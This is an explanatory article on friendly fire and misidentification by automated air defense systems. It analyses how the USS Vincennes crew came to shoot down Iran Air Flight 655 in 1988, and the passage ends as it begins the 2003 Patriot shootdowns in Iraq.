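# Fratricide and misidentification by automated air defense systems

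## How an air defense system decides what to shoot

An automated air defense system links radars, computers and weapons so that a small crew can find aircraft and missiles, work out which are hostile and shoot them down. The US Navy's shipboard version is Aegis, and the US Army's ground-based version is Patriot, which engages both aircraft and ballistic missiles. These systems track more objects and react faster than people could with only a radar screen. They have also killed people by mistake. The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet in Iraq in 2003.

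Fratricide, or friendly fire, is an attack on one's own or allied forces in the belief that they are hostile. Misidentification is the broader term for mistaking a friendly, neutral or civilian object for a hostile one, or the reverse. In *Avoiding Fratricide*, the Office of Technology Assessment (1993) reviewed past incidents for the US Congress and found that very few resulted from mechanical malfunction alone. In almost all of them, people fired deliberately at something they had wrongly identified. The review covered tanks and artillery as well as missiles, and it does not establish how much computers may have contributed to the mistaken decisions.

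### One engagement, from first contact to abort

A warship near a hostile coast may get its first sign of a threat before any radar contact. *Detect to Engage Sequence*, a US Navy training text, describes a receiver that picks up a foreign radar's emission, compares it with parameters in memory and displays the likely emitter and its rough bearing. Shortly afterwards, the ship also uses its own search radar.

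A single echo shows only that something reflected a radio pulse, so the computer links successive echoes into a track, a running record of one object's position, speed, height and assigned identity. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a companion chapter by the same congressional office, describes how this link can break when the radar loses an aircraft behind mountains or merges it with another flying close by. When a distinct echo returns, nobody can tell from the radar whether it comes from the same aircraft that took off from an enemy airfield.

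The system next classifies the track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile, or an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar emissions and so threatens the battery itself. Identification is a separate step that determines whose it is. A crew can get the class right and the owner wrong. A wrong class can also lead the crew to the wrong owner, because they are unlikely to suspect that a track the computer has labelled a ballistic missile is a friendly jet.

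The computer then ranks the tracks by threat, based roughly on what each could hit and how soon. For a ballistic missile, it predicts an impact area, which the Patriot console draws as an ellipse. The ranking measures urgency, so a friendly aircraft flying straight home to its carrier also ranks high.

Then a person, or the machine following rules a person wrote, decides whether to fire. US doctrine from the Joint Chiefs of Staff separates the authority to identify a track, the authority to commit a weapon, and the authority to engage, so several people may share the decision. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) notes that a Patriot operator can still abort a missile in flight. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for about 35 years and led the Army's study of its operators after 2003.

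Correct information at any one of these steps can prevent the shot. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore noted that the makers of better maps and radios and the makers of better identification equipment might each claim to prevent 75 percent of fratricides, and both could be right, because either remedy would prevent many of the same incidents. Similarly, the shares of blame that fall to the machine, its operators and the organisation that fielded both need not add up to 100 percent.

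### What the evidence about a track can and cannot show

Each track includes the target's speed, height and course. These clearly distinguish targets that fly very differently, since no airliner descends from the edge of space at several times the speed of sound. But a jet diving toward a radar and a missile homing on that radar can follow similar paths for several seconds, and an airliner and a military transport can fly the same profile for hours.

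The radar echo can also reveal an aircraft's engine type, because spinning engine blades shift the echo's frequency in a characteristic way. But as the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out, different aircraft can have the same engine, as the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport do. It is even harder to tell which side an aircraft belongs to when both sides buy from the same makers. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq and France fought on opposite sides and both flew French-made aircraft. In test-range exercises of that period, a few percent of the targets that such techniques marked as hostile were friendly.

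Commanders also identify aircraft by where they fly. They reserve strips of airspace for missile batteries and keep friendly aircraft out, except in designated corridors. Anything in a strip but outside the corridors counts as hostile. Enemy pilots can find the corridors by following friendly aircraft and then pass as friendly themselves, so commanders have to move the corridors often. A friendly pilot who uses an old corridor after a move looks hostile.

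A data network such as Link 16, on which friendly units share positions, identities and tracks, can give a battery information its own radar cannot, such as a report from a surveillance aircraft that saw the target take off. The receiving crew often cannot check this information. The Office of Technology Assessment compared such second-hand identification to artillery firing on a forward observer's word. Information can also arrive late. In 1993 Patriot batteries could not prove on their own that an aircraft was hostile and depended on higher headquarters, whose messages could saturate the data links in a large battle and be delayed.

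### IFF, and why silence proves little

IFF (identification friend or foe) works by radio query and reply. An interrogator beside the radar sends a coded query at 1,030 megahertz in the direction of the target. A transponder on the aircraft replies at 1,090 megahertz in all directions, and the interrogator matches the reply to the radar beam's bearing. In the older modes, a query is a pair of pulses, and the gap between them indicates which information is requested, with 8 microseconds for the aircraft's code and 21 microseconds for its altitude.

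| Mode | Users | What a reply carries | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Military | A mission or unit code | No |
| 3/A | Military and civilian | One of 4,096 codes, usually assigned for the flight | No |
| C | Military and civilian | Altitude | No |
| S | Mainly civilian | A permanent address unique to the aircraft, and other data | No |
| 4 | Military | Proof that the transponder holds the current key | Yes |
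| 5 | Military | The same, with newer encryption and signals | Yes |

An unencrypted reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy can fit a transponder too. A Mode 4 reply is much stronger evidence. The query contains up to 32 pulses of encrypted data, and the transponder checks each query and answers only those that pass. A valid reply therefore means the aircraft almost certainly carries friendly equipment with the right key.

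A missing reply can have many innocent causes. The aircraft may be an airliner, which has no Mode 4, or belong to an ally with incompatible equipment. The pilot may have switched the transponder off. Several pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that they did so on entering enemy airspace over Vietnam, for fear that its replies would give them away. The interrogator and transponder must hold the same key and change it regularly, so a transponder with an expired key will not answer a valid query. An enemy may be jamming. In busy airspace, hundreds of queries a second can saturate a transponder. Replies can also collide. An old-style reply lasts about 20 microseconds, in which a radio wave travels about 6 kilometres, so replies from two aircraft at nearly the same distance overlap and become unreadable. European Security & Defence's *Identification Friend or Foe* (2022) describes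 the civilian solution of giving each aircraft its own address and querying one at a time.

The set may also be broken. Armada International's *Who Goes There* (2017) quotes the British board that investigated the jet lost in 2003. The board thought a power supply failure was the most likely reason for the missing reply, and the cockpit may not have shown the crew that anything was wrong.

Guidance has differed on how to treat an aircraft that does not reply to an IFF query. *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, an older US Navy textbook, taught that a ship must assume the aircraft is an enemy. The Office of Technology Assessment held that IFF identifies only friends, and that rules of engagement must settle what to do about everyone else. The Office's view is the sounder account of what IFF can establish. The textbook's instruction is itself a rule of engagement, written for a ship that may not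 survive if it fails to recognize an enemy.

The US military knew of the weakness before it invaded Iraq. In November 2001 a joint military council ordered work to strengthen the procedures for Mode 4, and ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* followed in December 2002, three months before the invasion. Mode 4's successor, Mode 5, adds a random delay to keep neighbouring replies apart and a "lethal interrogation", a final query just before firing that a transponder answers even on standby. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), covers a large trial off the US East Coast in June 2013. Most of the equipment worked together, but Patriot and Aegis, the two systems with the most to gain, could not yet make full use of the lethal interrogation. Some command systems also could not pass Mode 5 identities directly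 over Link 16 because the services had not all installed the same version of the message standard.

### Ninety seconds

At sea there is very little time to check all this evidence. An anti-ship missile can fly a few metres above the waves to stay below the radar horizon for as long as possible. In normal weather, the distance to that horizon in kilometres is about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile at 4.5 metres, the distance is 27 kilometres, which the missile covers in 90 seconds at 300 metres a second.

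The crew cannot spend all 90 seconds deciding, because the interceptor needs time to reach its target. The NATO Sea Sparrow, a common ship self-defense missile, intercepts best between 1.5 and 6.5 kilometres from the ship, after 6 to 25 seconds of flight, according to the National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001).

| Time since detection | Missile's distance | Event |
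|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 27 km | The radar first detects the missile |
| 43 s | 14 km | Latest launch for an intercept at 6.5 km |
| 68 s | 6.5 km | That interceptor hits or misses |
| 79 s | 3.3 km | Latest launch for an intercept at 1.5 km |
| 90 s | 0 km | Impact |

That leaves 43 seconds for tracking, classifying, identifying, ranking and deciding. If the first shot misses, about 11 seconds remain to notice and fire again. Boord and Hoffman calculate in *Missile Defense Problem* that a missile travelling at the speed of sound comes 3.43 kilometres closer during a 10-second reaction time. A missile travelling at 700 metres a second would leave 39 seconds in all, less than the 43 seconds available before the first launch against the slower missile. According to CIMSEC, a naval affairs site, weather can bend radar energy along the surface and reveal a missile tens of miles beyond the usual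 horizon, but it can also create false contacts.

In *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, Bertuccelli (2004) estimated that detecting and reporting a launch takes 20 seconds, that the Patriot crew needs 10 to 60 seconds to verify and identify the target, and that selecting a launcher and loading the missile's data takes another 20. These are rough numbers from a student presentation, for ballistic missiles that take three to seven minutes to arrive. Against the sea-skimmer, a 50-second total would already miss the first launch, and a 100-second total would use up all the time available.

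Navies and armies automated this work because engagements leave little time to react. Ousborne, in an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a long-standing Navy contractor, called more automation essential to shorten reaction time. Whitely, writing for the same laboratory, described ships near a coast that must detect small, fast, low-flying targets just as they cross the horizon and rely on automated processes to select and fire weapons. For land-based systems, Hawley considers ballistic missile engagements too complex and too short for a person to take part directly.

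### Manual, semi-automatic, automatic

In manual operation, the computer displays tracks, and people identify the target, choose the weapon and fire. In semi-automatic mode, the system recommends an engagement but does not fire unless a person orders it. In automatic mode, the system fires on any target that meets its criteria unless a person stops it. Bertuccelli calls the semi-automatic mode management by consent and the automatic mode management by exception.

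The crew's role depends on the mode. Under consent, the crew judges each track and can draw on information from outside the computer, such as a radio call, a flight schedule, or knowledge of where the friendly squadrons are. Under exception, people make most of the judgement beforehand, when they choose the criteria and decide to switch the mode on. Prengaman describes a ship-defense concept that operates under "automated rules of engagement defined by doctrine". During the engagement, the crew has only supervisory control, which means monitoring the system and stepping in when it errs. The Phalanx gun, a warship's last defense, is about the most automated example. According to *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, it searches for, detects, tracks and evaluates targets, fires at them, and assesses its own kills, and the operator can override it.

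A U.S. Army manual for Patriot from the 1980s lists one switch for automatic or semi-automatic engagement and another for automatic or manual identification. A crew can therefore have full control over firing but rely on the computer's identification of the target. Knowing that a human gave the order to fire is not enough to tell whether a human identified the target.

### The two errors

An air defense system can err by firing on a friend or by letting an enemy through. Suppose the system gives every track a hostility score and fires on any track that scores above a threshold. In an invented example, friendly tracks score 40 on average and enemy tracks 60, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

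| Firing threshold | Friends fired on, per 100 | Enemies let through, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 2 |
| 50 | 16 | 16 |
| 60 | 2 | 50 |

Every move of the threshold buys fewer errors of one kind with more of the other. Both fall only if the information improves. With average scores of 30 and 70, a threshold of 50 gives 2 errors of each kind. (These are rates for each group. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a low rate can put more friends than enemies among the targets.)

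A second, independent test can give the crew better information. The Office of Technology Assessment considered a hypothetical case in which two identification methods each mistake 10 percent of friends for enemies. If the crew fires only when both identify an aircraft as an enemy, 1 percent of friends (10 percent of 10 percent) remain at risk. The office added that real failures may not be independent, since battle damage could both disable a transponder and alter the aircraft's signature. Requiring both tests also means the crew won't fire on an enemy that fools either one.

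The right threshold depends on how much harm each error would do. If F is the harm from shooting down a friend and M the harm from letting an enemy through, firing has the lower expected harm once the probability that the target is hostile exceeds F / (F + M). Bertuccelli put the deaths from shooting down a friendly aircraft at fewer than 10 and from missing a ballistic missile at possibly thousands. If F is 10 and M is 1,000, the threshold is about 1 percent. That figure assumes the worst case for the missile, but it shows how a rational commander can end up with a system that fires on weak evidence.

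Rules of engagement follow the same reasoning. In wartime, Navy fighters and ships around a carrier treat an approaching unidentified aircraft as hostile until shown otherwise, because a single attacker that gets through could cripple the carrier. NATO's plans for defending central Europe in depth assumed the opposite, since an intruder that passed one layer would meet another. In the 1991 Gulf War, commanders did not let Patriot batteries fire on aircraft at all. The batteries shot down no friendly aircraft, though many strayed into Army air defense areas. But according to the Office of Technology Assessment, Patriot also played essentially no part in defense against aircraft.

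Waiting for better evidence is often risky. Maj. Bill McKean, a US Army officer who ran a combat identification project, explained in DVIDS's *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties* (1999) that weapons can reach targets too far away to identify, and that a soldier who waits to be sure has lost the advantage. Crews also unintentionally change how much evidence they need to judge an aircraft hostile. In US training exercises, air defenders who had just come under attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile. The crews of the shortest-range weapons in these exercises made the most identification errors because they had the least time before the aircraft reached them.

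### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Crews can misuse a machine's output by trusting it too much or too little. Automation bias means accepting the output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, an operator might hear over the radio that a friendly jet is returning, see his console mark a track on the same bearing as a hostile missile, and fire without asking about the jet. Algorithm aversion means rejecting output that is better than one's own judgement. An operator who is right 80 times in 100 might see a classifier that is right 95 times in 100 raise one false alarm, overrule it on the next track, and let a real missile through.

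Hawley identifies unwarranted reliance on automation as a major contributor to the 2003 shootdowns. He also warns that in a mass missile attack, operators who trust the system too little could hold it back until the attack overwhelms them.

The term "automation bias" fits an accident only if the machine's output was wrong and the operator could have discovered this in the time available. It needs care because it is easy to apply to any accident involving a computer. It does not fit when the display was right and the crew misread it. Nor does it fit when the crew had ten seconds, no second source of information and orders to trust the system, because the people who set those conditions had already decided how much checking there would be.

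## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died. It was one of the first combat engagements for Aegis, the cruiser's combat system. The ship's crew believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter descending toward them.

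The main source is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, and Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added their own assessments. Aegis had recorded its radar measurements and most of the buttons the operators pressed, so Fogarty could compare the crew's testimony with a second-by-second record, but the tapes did not preserve what the captain and his two closest assistants did at their consoles.

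### The gunfight

The US Navy was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the war between Iran and Iraq. After an Iraqi jet mistakenly hit the frigate Stark in May 1987, killing 37 sailors, commanders told captains they did not have to wait to be fired on before shooting. In April 1988 Iranian F-4 fighters flew from Bandar Abbas during a day of fighting with US ships. Iran moved at least one F-14 to the same airfield on 25 June, and US intelligence warned of an attack around the Fourth of July weekend.

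Bandar Abbas was also a civilian airport, with ten airline flights scheduled for 3 July. Air routes covered at least half of the Gulf's navigable water. But a standing order required US ships to label every air track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". US crews would therefore presume Flight 655 hostile before anyone had looked at its behaviour. Crist ordered a correction to that guidance after the shootdown.

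Early that morning, the crew of the frigate Elmer Montgomery saw Iranian gunboats approach a merchant ship, and the local surface commander sent Vincennes north to investigate. At 06:15 (Greenwich time, three and a half hours behind Iran), the cruiser's helicopter crew reported fire from one group of boats. Vincennes closed at high speed, and its crew asked for permission to shoot. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force, first asked whether the boats were leaving. The crew replied that they were coming closer. The cruiser fired from 06:43 to 07:03, and the airliner's entire flight took place during this gun battle.

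### Seven minutes

Flight 655 took off at 06:47, 27 minutes late, and began a normal climb toward 14,000 feet. The table shows its distance from Vincennes in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each) and the height Aegis recorded.

| Time | Distance | Height in feet | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | The radar detects the aircraft over the runway |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military IFF code, and the crew starts to call the aircraft an F-14 |
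| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | Vincennes tells Less that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds his fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | The frigate Sides gives the last warning on the civilian frequency |
| 06:54:00 | 12 | 12,370 | The captain turns the firing key five seconds later |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | The first of two missiles leaves the ship |
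| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The missiles hit |

The forward gun jammed during these minutes. The ship turned with full rudder at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the consoles in the combat information center.

Captain Will Rogers did not fire at 20 miles because the ship had picked up no radar signals from the aircraft. If it was an attacker, he could not wait much longer, because his own missiles became less effective inside 10 miles and Iran had Maverick missiles with a range of up to 13 miles. Rogers first heard of a possible threat about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided, but he was directing the fight against the boats for most of that time. Crist estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

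The US ships sent nine radio warnings, five on the military distress frequency and four on the civilian one, and received no reply. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably not monitoring the civilian distress channel, because they were busy with the climb and had to talk to two control centers. He also found the warnings ambiguous. Those from Vincennes gave a course, a speed and a height or position, and some addressed an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14". An airliner's crew could hear such a message and assume it was for someone else. Only the warning from Sides, the last on the civilian frequency, quoted the transponder code, which the pilots had set and would have recognized. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, the officer at the air-defense console on Vincennes got permission to point a fire-control radar at it, which standing orders listed as a further form of warning. The tapes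 show that a minute later he had still not completed the steps to do so. Airliners normally carry no equipment to detect such a radar anyway.

Obeying a warning could also be dangerous in such crowded airspace. On 8 June, a British Airways flight had followed another US warship's order to turn and immediately came close to colliding with a second airliner.

### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

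Later that day Vincennes sent its superiors a description of the aircraft that differed from its own tapes in almost every respect.

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Height near launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF | Mode 3, code 6760 | Mode 2, code 1100, and Mode 3, code 6675 |
| Aircraft type | Not determined by the system | F-14 |

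Witnesses on Sides, about 18 miles away, also remembered a climbing aircraft. Fogarty therefore trusted the tapes and concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. The errors arose in how the crew read the displays and reported to the captain. The false identification came several minutes before the false report of a descent, and the two had different causes.

### How an airliner became an F-14

The identification supervisor, an enlisted operator, had a device that queried transponders and showed him the raw replies. He selected the airliner's symbol as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The device accepted replies only from a fixed range of distances, called a range gate, which did not move with the symbol, so the supervisor was still querying the airfield while the airliner flew six or seven miles toward the ship.

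He saw a reply in Mode 2, a military mode, with the code 1100, which intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. That aircraft would normally have been too far away to detect, but the air near the sea surface that morning trapped radio waves and carried them well beyond the horizon. Fogarty could not establish which aircraft had sent the reply. It could have been a C-130 transport, an F-4 or an F-14.

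This is the best supported of the proposed mechanisms, because the tapes show how long the supervisor kept the track selected. They also show that the correct information was available. The main Aegis computer matches each reply to a track by its position, and from take-off to impact it attached only Mode 3 replies, code 6760, to the airliner. After the supervisor's announcement, another operator queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode 3 reply. The crew had counted one Mode 2 reply as evidence for an F-14, but they did not withdraw the identification when the new query failed to produce another.

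The Mode 3 reply did not prove that the aircraft was an airliner either, because US ships had seen Iranian military aircraft use that mode too.

Several men also remembered an early report of an F-14 that they believed came from the ship's signals intelligence room. The staff there denied making it. Fogarty thought the staff probably had made it, while Crist accepted their denial. If Crist was right, part of the crew believed two independent sources had identified an F-14 when there was only one.

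At 06:50 an operator typed "F-14" beside the aircraft's symbol on the large screen. The crew then passed the identification to other ships and to Less. One officer told Captain Rogers and his air-warfare adviser that the track was a "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft). Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this, and the F-14 identification did not change.

The identification supervisor could have corrected the mistake using the flight schedule. He checked it when the aircraft first appeared but did not match the track to Flight 655. The flight was scheduled to leave at 09:50 local time on Sundays and Tuesdays, and it left at 10:17 on Sunday, 3 July. The delay may have misled him, or he may have made an error converting local time to Greenwich time. U.S. Department of Defense investigators did not determine which. The 27-minute delay was a weak reason to suspect the aircraft, although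 Crowe counted it as one. The next scheduled departure was at 12:40, so a late Flight 655 was the only airliner on the schedule that could have been taking off.

The crew had almost no way to learn of the delay by radio. US ships in the Gulf had only one radio for the civilian VHF band. It was tuned to the distress frequency, so the crew could not also listen to the airliner's routine conversation with the tower, and changing the radio's preset channels could take an hour.

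Rogers also thought the aircraft was off its route. It was inside the 20-mile-wide airway, a little over three miles from the center, but he had seen airliners keep close to the centerline. His adviser's screen showed the airway as a single line, without its width.

### How a climb became a descent

Crowe called the false report of a descent by far the most puzzling mistake. The report came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, an operator who passed the aircraft's distance and altitude to the command team over an internal voice circuit.

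The large screens that Rogers and his assistants used did not show altitude. An operator had to select the track and read the altitude from a small text display on a console. That display showed only the current value, so to tell whether the aircraft was climbing, the operator had to remember one reading and compare it with the next. Rogers's own display was set to follow the boats, and he relied on spoken reports about the air threat.

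The display explains why nobody in command saw the climb at a glance, but not why the coordinator reported a descent. Crist argued that the coordinator could not have been reading his console, which would have shown the altitude rising steadily. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator may have given only distances, which listeners took for altitudes, or may have confused the two numbers on the display.

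The figures fit this suggestion well. At 06:54:00 the aircraft was 12 miles away at 12,370 feet, so "twelve" would have been roughly right for both miles and thousands of feet. After that, the distance fell while the height rose. The coordinator remembered calling out figures once a mile after 11 miles, and remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, though its true height there was 12,950 feet. Crist described the reported descent as 1,000 feet per mile, the same rate a listener would infer if he heard miles as thousands of feet. A mix-up of the two numbers would explain the reports without supposing that the coordinator misread a rising number as a falling one, though the figures do not prove that he mixed them up.

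The timing of the reported descent is less certain than the official accounts suggest. Crowe put the first report of a descent 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. But the coordinator testified that he reported falling altitude at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at 9, and that he remembered no change between 15 and 11 miles. According to the recorded distances, the aircraft passed 11 miles at about 06:54:10, a few seconds after Rogers had turned the key. Other witnesses placed the descent earlier, and Rogers testified that he had heard of it before deciding. The internal command circuit is not on the list of circuits the ship recorded, so these accounts rely on memory.

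Some of those memories are demonstrably wrong. One air controller recalled the aircraft at 7,800 feet and 6 miles, but that was the height of the falling wreckage 33 seconds after the missiles hit. Another operator reported hearing of a drop of 5,000 to 6,000 feet, although his console showed no heights. The number of witnesses who remembered a descent is therefore much weaker evidence than it first appears.

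### The changed track number

A second explanation for the false reports is confusion over the airliner's track number. Vincennes first assigned it 4474. Sides detected it separately and assigned it 4131, and the track became 4131 on Link 11, the ships' shared data network. At 06:51 the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the network and transmitted 4474 as the track number of a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, 100 to 120 miles away.

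Anyone on Vincennes who then called up 4474 to check the airliner would have seen the wrong aircraft. Nancy Roberts and Kristen Dotterway, of the Naval Postgraduate School, later examined this possibility. Fogarty had ruled out a "crossover", in which two aircraft carry the airliner's number, 4131, at once. But the mistake could have happened without a crossover if just one person had used the old number.

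One operator selected track 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when the display would have shown 11,900 feet and 448 knots. That speed is close to the 445 knots the ship later reported for the airliner, although the airliner never exceeded about 385. The mix-up may explain the reported speed, but the similarity doesn't prove it.

It explains the descent less well. A reading of 11,900 feet does not match 7,800, and five seconds is little time to notice a trend. Aegis also dropped track 4474 about 40 seconds after the operator selected it. Even if he selected it at the very end of 06:52, the track was gone by about 06:53:45. According to Crowe, the altitudes the captain received were correct until then. Console records are missing, so Rogers or his adviser may also have looked at 4474, but they could have done so only during the same short period.

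### Scenario fulfillment

Fogarty asked the Navy's medical corps why the crew's accounts differed so much from the tapes. A psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed, proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced that a certain event is under way may unconsciously distort new information to fit it. On this account, the coordinator became certain the aircraft was an F-14 when he heard of the Mode 2 reply, and he perceived a descent because an attacking F-14 would descend toward its target.

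Some evidence supports this. The crew expected an attack and had identified the aircraft as an F-14 before the reports that it was descending. The coordinator feared that the boats were distracting his superiors, so he used every gap on the voice circuit to remind them of the aircraft. Witnesses remembered him shouting toward the end. The medical team also thought that he saw the officer in charge of the ship's air defense as weak and inexperienced and took the lead himself. Others then accepted his reports without checking them.

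The expectation had some basis. F-14s had flown from Bandar Abbas every day for more than a week, and on the two previous mornings their patrols had begun at 07:00, 13 minutes later than this take-off. Of 150 challenges by US ships in the preceding month, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and 2 to airliners. But crews challenged only aircraft they already found suspicious. Airliners outnumbered F-14s among all departures from Bandar Abbas, with ten airline flights scheduled that day compared with about one F-14 patrol.

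Scenario fulfillment is much better supported as an explanation of what the crew failed to check than of what the coordinator perceived. The Mode 2 reply was a real signal attributed to the wrong aircraft, so the first error required no distortion of perception. Confusing distance with height could have produced the second. The medical team worked backward from a known outcome, and almost any mistake that made the aircraft seem more dangerous would have counted as support for scenario fulfillment. Fogarty wrote only that stress and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role". Expectation does explain why a single reply outweighed all the evidence that followed, and why a report of a diving fighter seemed so plausible that the crew didn't verify it.

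### Automation bias or algorithm aversion?

Some writers treat Vincennes as a case of automation bias, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite it as an example of algorithm aversion in *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of how military cadets use machine advice. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output under extreme stress.

The official record does not support that description. Aegis did not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and Crowe stressed that nobody had ever advertised it as able to. He added that the sensors gave no clear indication that the track was not an F-14. The track began as an assumed enemy because of the standing order, and an operator then labeled it an F-14. The system never identified it as an airliner, so the crew had no such identification to overrule.

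A weaker version of the claim by Kahn and colleagues is true. Aegis displayed a rising height and a Mode 3 code, and the crew acted on human reports that conflicted with them. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if the computer had been his only source of tactical information. But the air-warfare adviser overlooked the display rather than rejecting it. He could have read the true height from the console in front of him and did not look. He said afterwards that he had no reason to doubt the men who reported the descent, and there is no sign that he distrusted the machine.

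One step partly fits the definition of automation bias, because the crew accepted a reading despite other evidence. The identification supervisor took the code on his device to be a reply from the selected track, and the crew kept to that reading although the main computer showed no such code. The design also made this mistake easy to make, because the range gate stayed behind when the track's symbol moved.

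The label does not fit the rest of the incident, because Aegis did not prompt the crew to fire. Its display showed the aircraft's altitude correctly, and none of the automatic alerts the crew had programmed went off during the engagement. People chose the target and ordered the launch. The officer at the air-defense console had to press buttons repeatedly because he had not completed the steps the system required.

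Trust in Aegis may have mattered more for Admiral Less, who was aboard another ship. His data link was not working, so he could not check the reports from Vincennes, the most advanced air defense ship in the fleet. Fogarty listed confidence in the capability of Aegis among the reasons Less agreed to the engagement, although the identification Less accepted came from people rather than from Aegis.

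### Crew, captain or interface

U.S. Department of Defense reviewers disagreed about how much the crew's errors mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal, and he criticized the air-warfare adviser for passing it on without looking at his console. Crowe doubted that either the wrong IFF code or the wrong altitude changed the outcome. He argued that the track would have remained an assumed enemy even without the F-14 label, and that even a climbing aircraft could have attacked.

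Crowe's argument clears the operators of causing the shootdown but strengthens the case against the rules. If an aircraft could take off from a shared airport, climb normally along an airway, answer on Mode 3 and still be shot down without any mistake by the ship's crew, then the decisive judgements were the order that presumed it hostile and the choice of where to fight.

Critics of the captain start from that choice. Commander David Carlson, who commanded Sides, wrote in 1989 that Vincennes had behaved aggressively in the weeks before the shootdown. The cruiser entered Iranian territorial waters during the gunfight, although its crew said in some radio warnings to the aircraft that the ship was in international waters. By 06:54 the ship was within a mile of the airway's centerline, so an aircraft flying the normal route to Dubai would head almost straight at it. Rogers counted this closing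 course as a sign of hostile intent.

The comparison with Sides also favours the critics. Some of its crew judged the same aircraft to be a commercial flight, and one witness remembered men yelling about an airliner. Another noted that it was at 11,000 feet, judged it no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. But the crew of Sides had an easier problem, because their ship was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was crossing rather than approaching from their position.

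The Navy argued that Rogers had acted properly on what he knew. The boats had fired on his helicopter and then approached his ships, and the rules of engagement allowed pursuit into Iranian waters while attackers remained an imminent threat. He asked permission before firing on the boats, held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, and had no time or nearby fighter to identify it by sight. Fogarty found no negligence, and Crowe held that Iran bore the main responsibility because it had let an airliner fly into a battle. These arguments defend Rogers well against the charge that he fired recklessly on the information he was given, but less well on why that information was so poor, because he had arranged the watch himself.

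Before the ship reached the Gulf, Rogers had made his most trusted air-defense officer his personal adviser. The adviser also had to report by radio on the air and surface fighting. The ship's regular air-defense post went to an officer who had not finished qualifying for it and became little more than a console operator. Fogarty found that this arrangement left the adviser less able to judge the aircraft independently. Crist thought the change was tactically sound but concluded that it had removed a check on the operators' reports.

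Others object that blaming human error excused a poor interface. The official statement that Aegis performed as designed is accurate, but their complaint is that the design itself contributed to the errors. The ship's best radar measured the aircraft's altitude correctly, but the commanders' screens did not show it. The IFF device could also query a different place from the one the operator appeared to be querying.

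The Navy partly conceded the point. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the range gate follow the selected track. Crowe asked for a display of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and for more human engineering to help commanders separate crucial information from the rest. The case also prompted Navy research on decision aids. Better displays would probably have shown that the reported descent was false, but they might not have saved the airliner if Crowe was right that Rogers would also have fired on a climbing aircraft.

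Training had also not prepared the crew well to identify airliners. The Navy sent Vincennes to the Gulf at short notice, and the ship missed two exercises that normally came before such a deployment. In a large exercise off the Philippines in May, the crew had to pick out attackers from among other military aircraft and ordinary air traffic, but they told friend from foe mainly by Mode 4, the encrypted IFF reply that airliners cannot give. Fogarty recommended that future exercises include aircraft flying like airliners, with the right transponder codes, close to simulated hostile targets.

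## Patriot batteries against friendly aircraft in Iraq, 2003

In the first two weeks of the US-led invasion of Iraq, which began in March 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three men aboard. Between the two shootdowns, a US Air Force F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery after its radar had locked on to his aircraft. Patriot's computer labelled targets wrongly in Iraq, whereas the Aegis computer on Vincennes had tracked the airliner correctly, so the Iraq cases are a better test of how crews respond to a computer error.

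The batteries were in the region mainly to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), they destroyed all nine they engaged, while coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties. Hawley counts eleven missile engagements in all, including two in which the batteries hit friendly jets.

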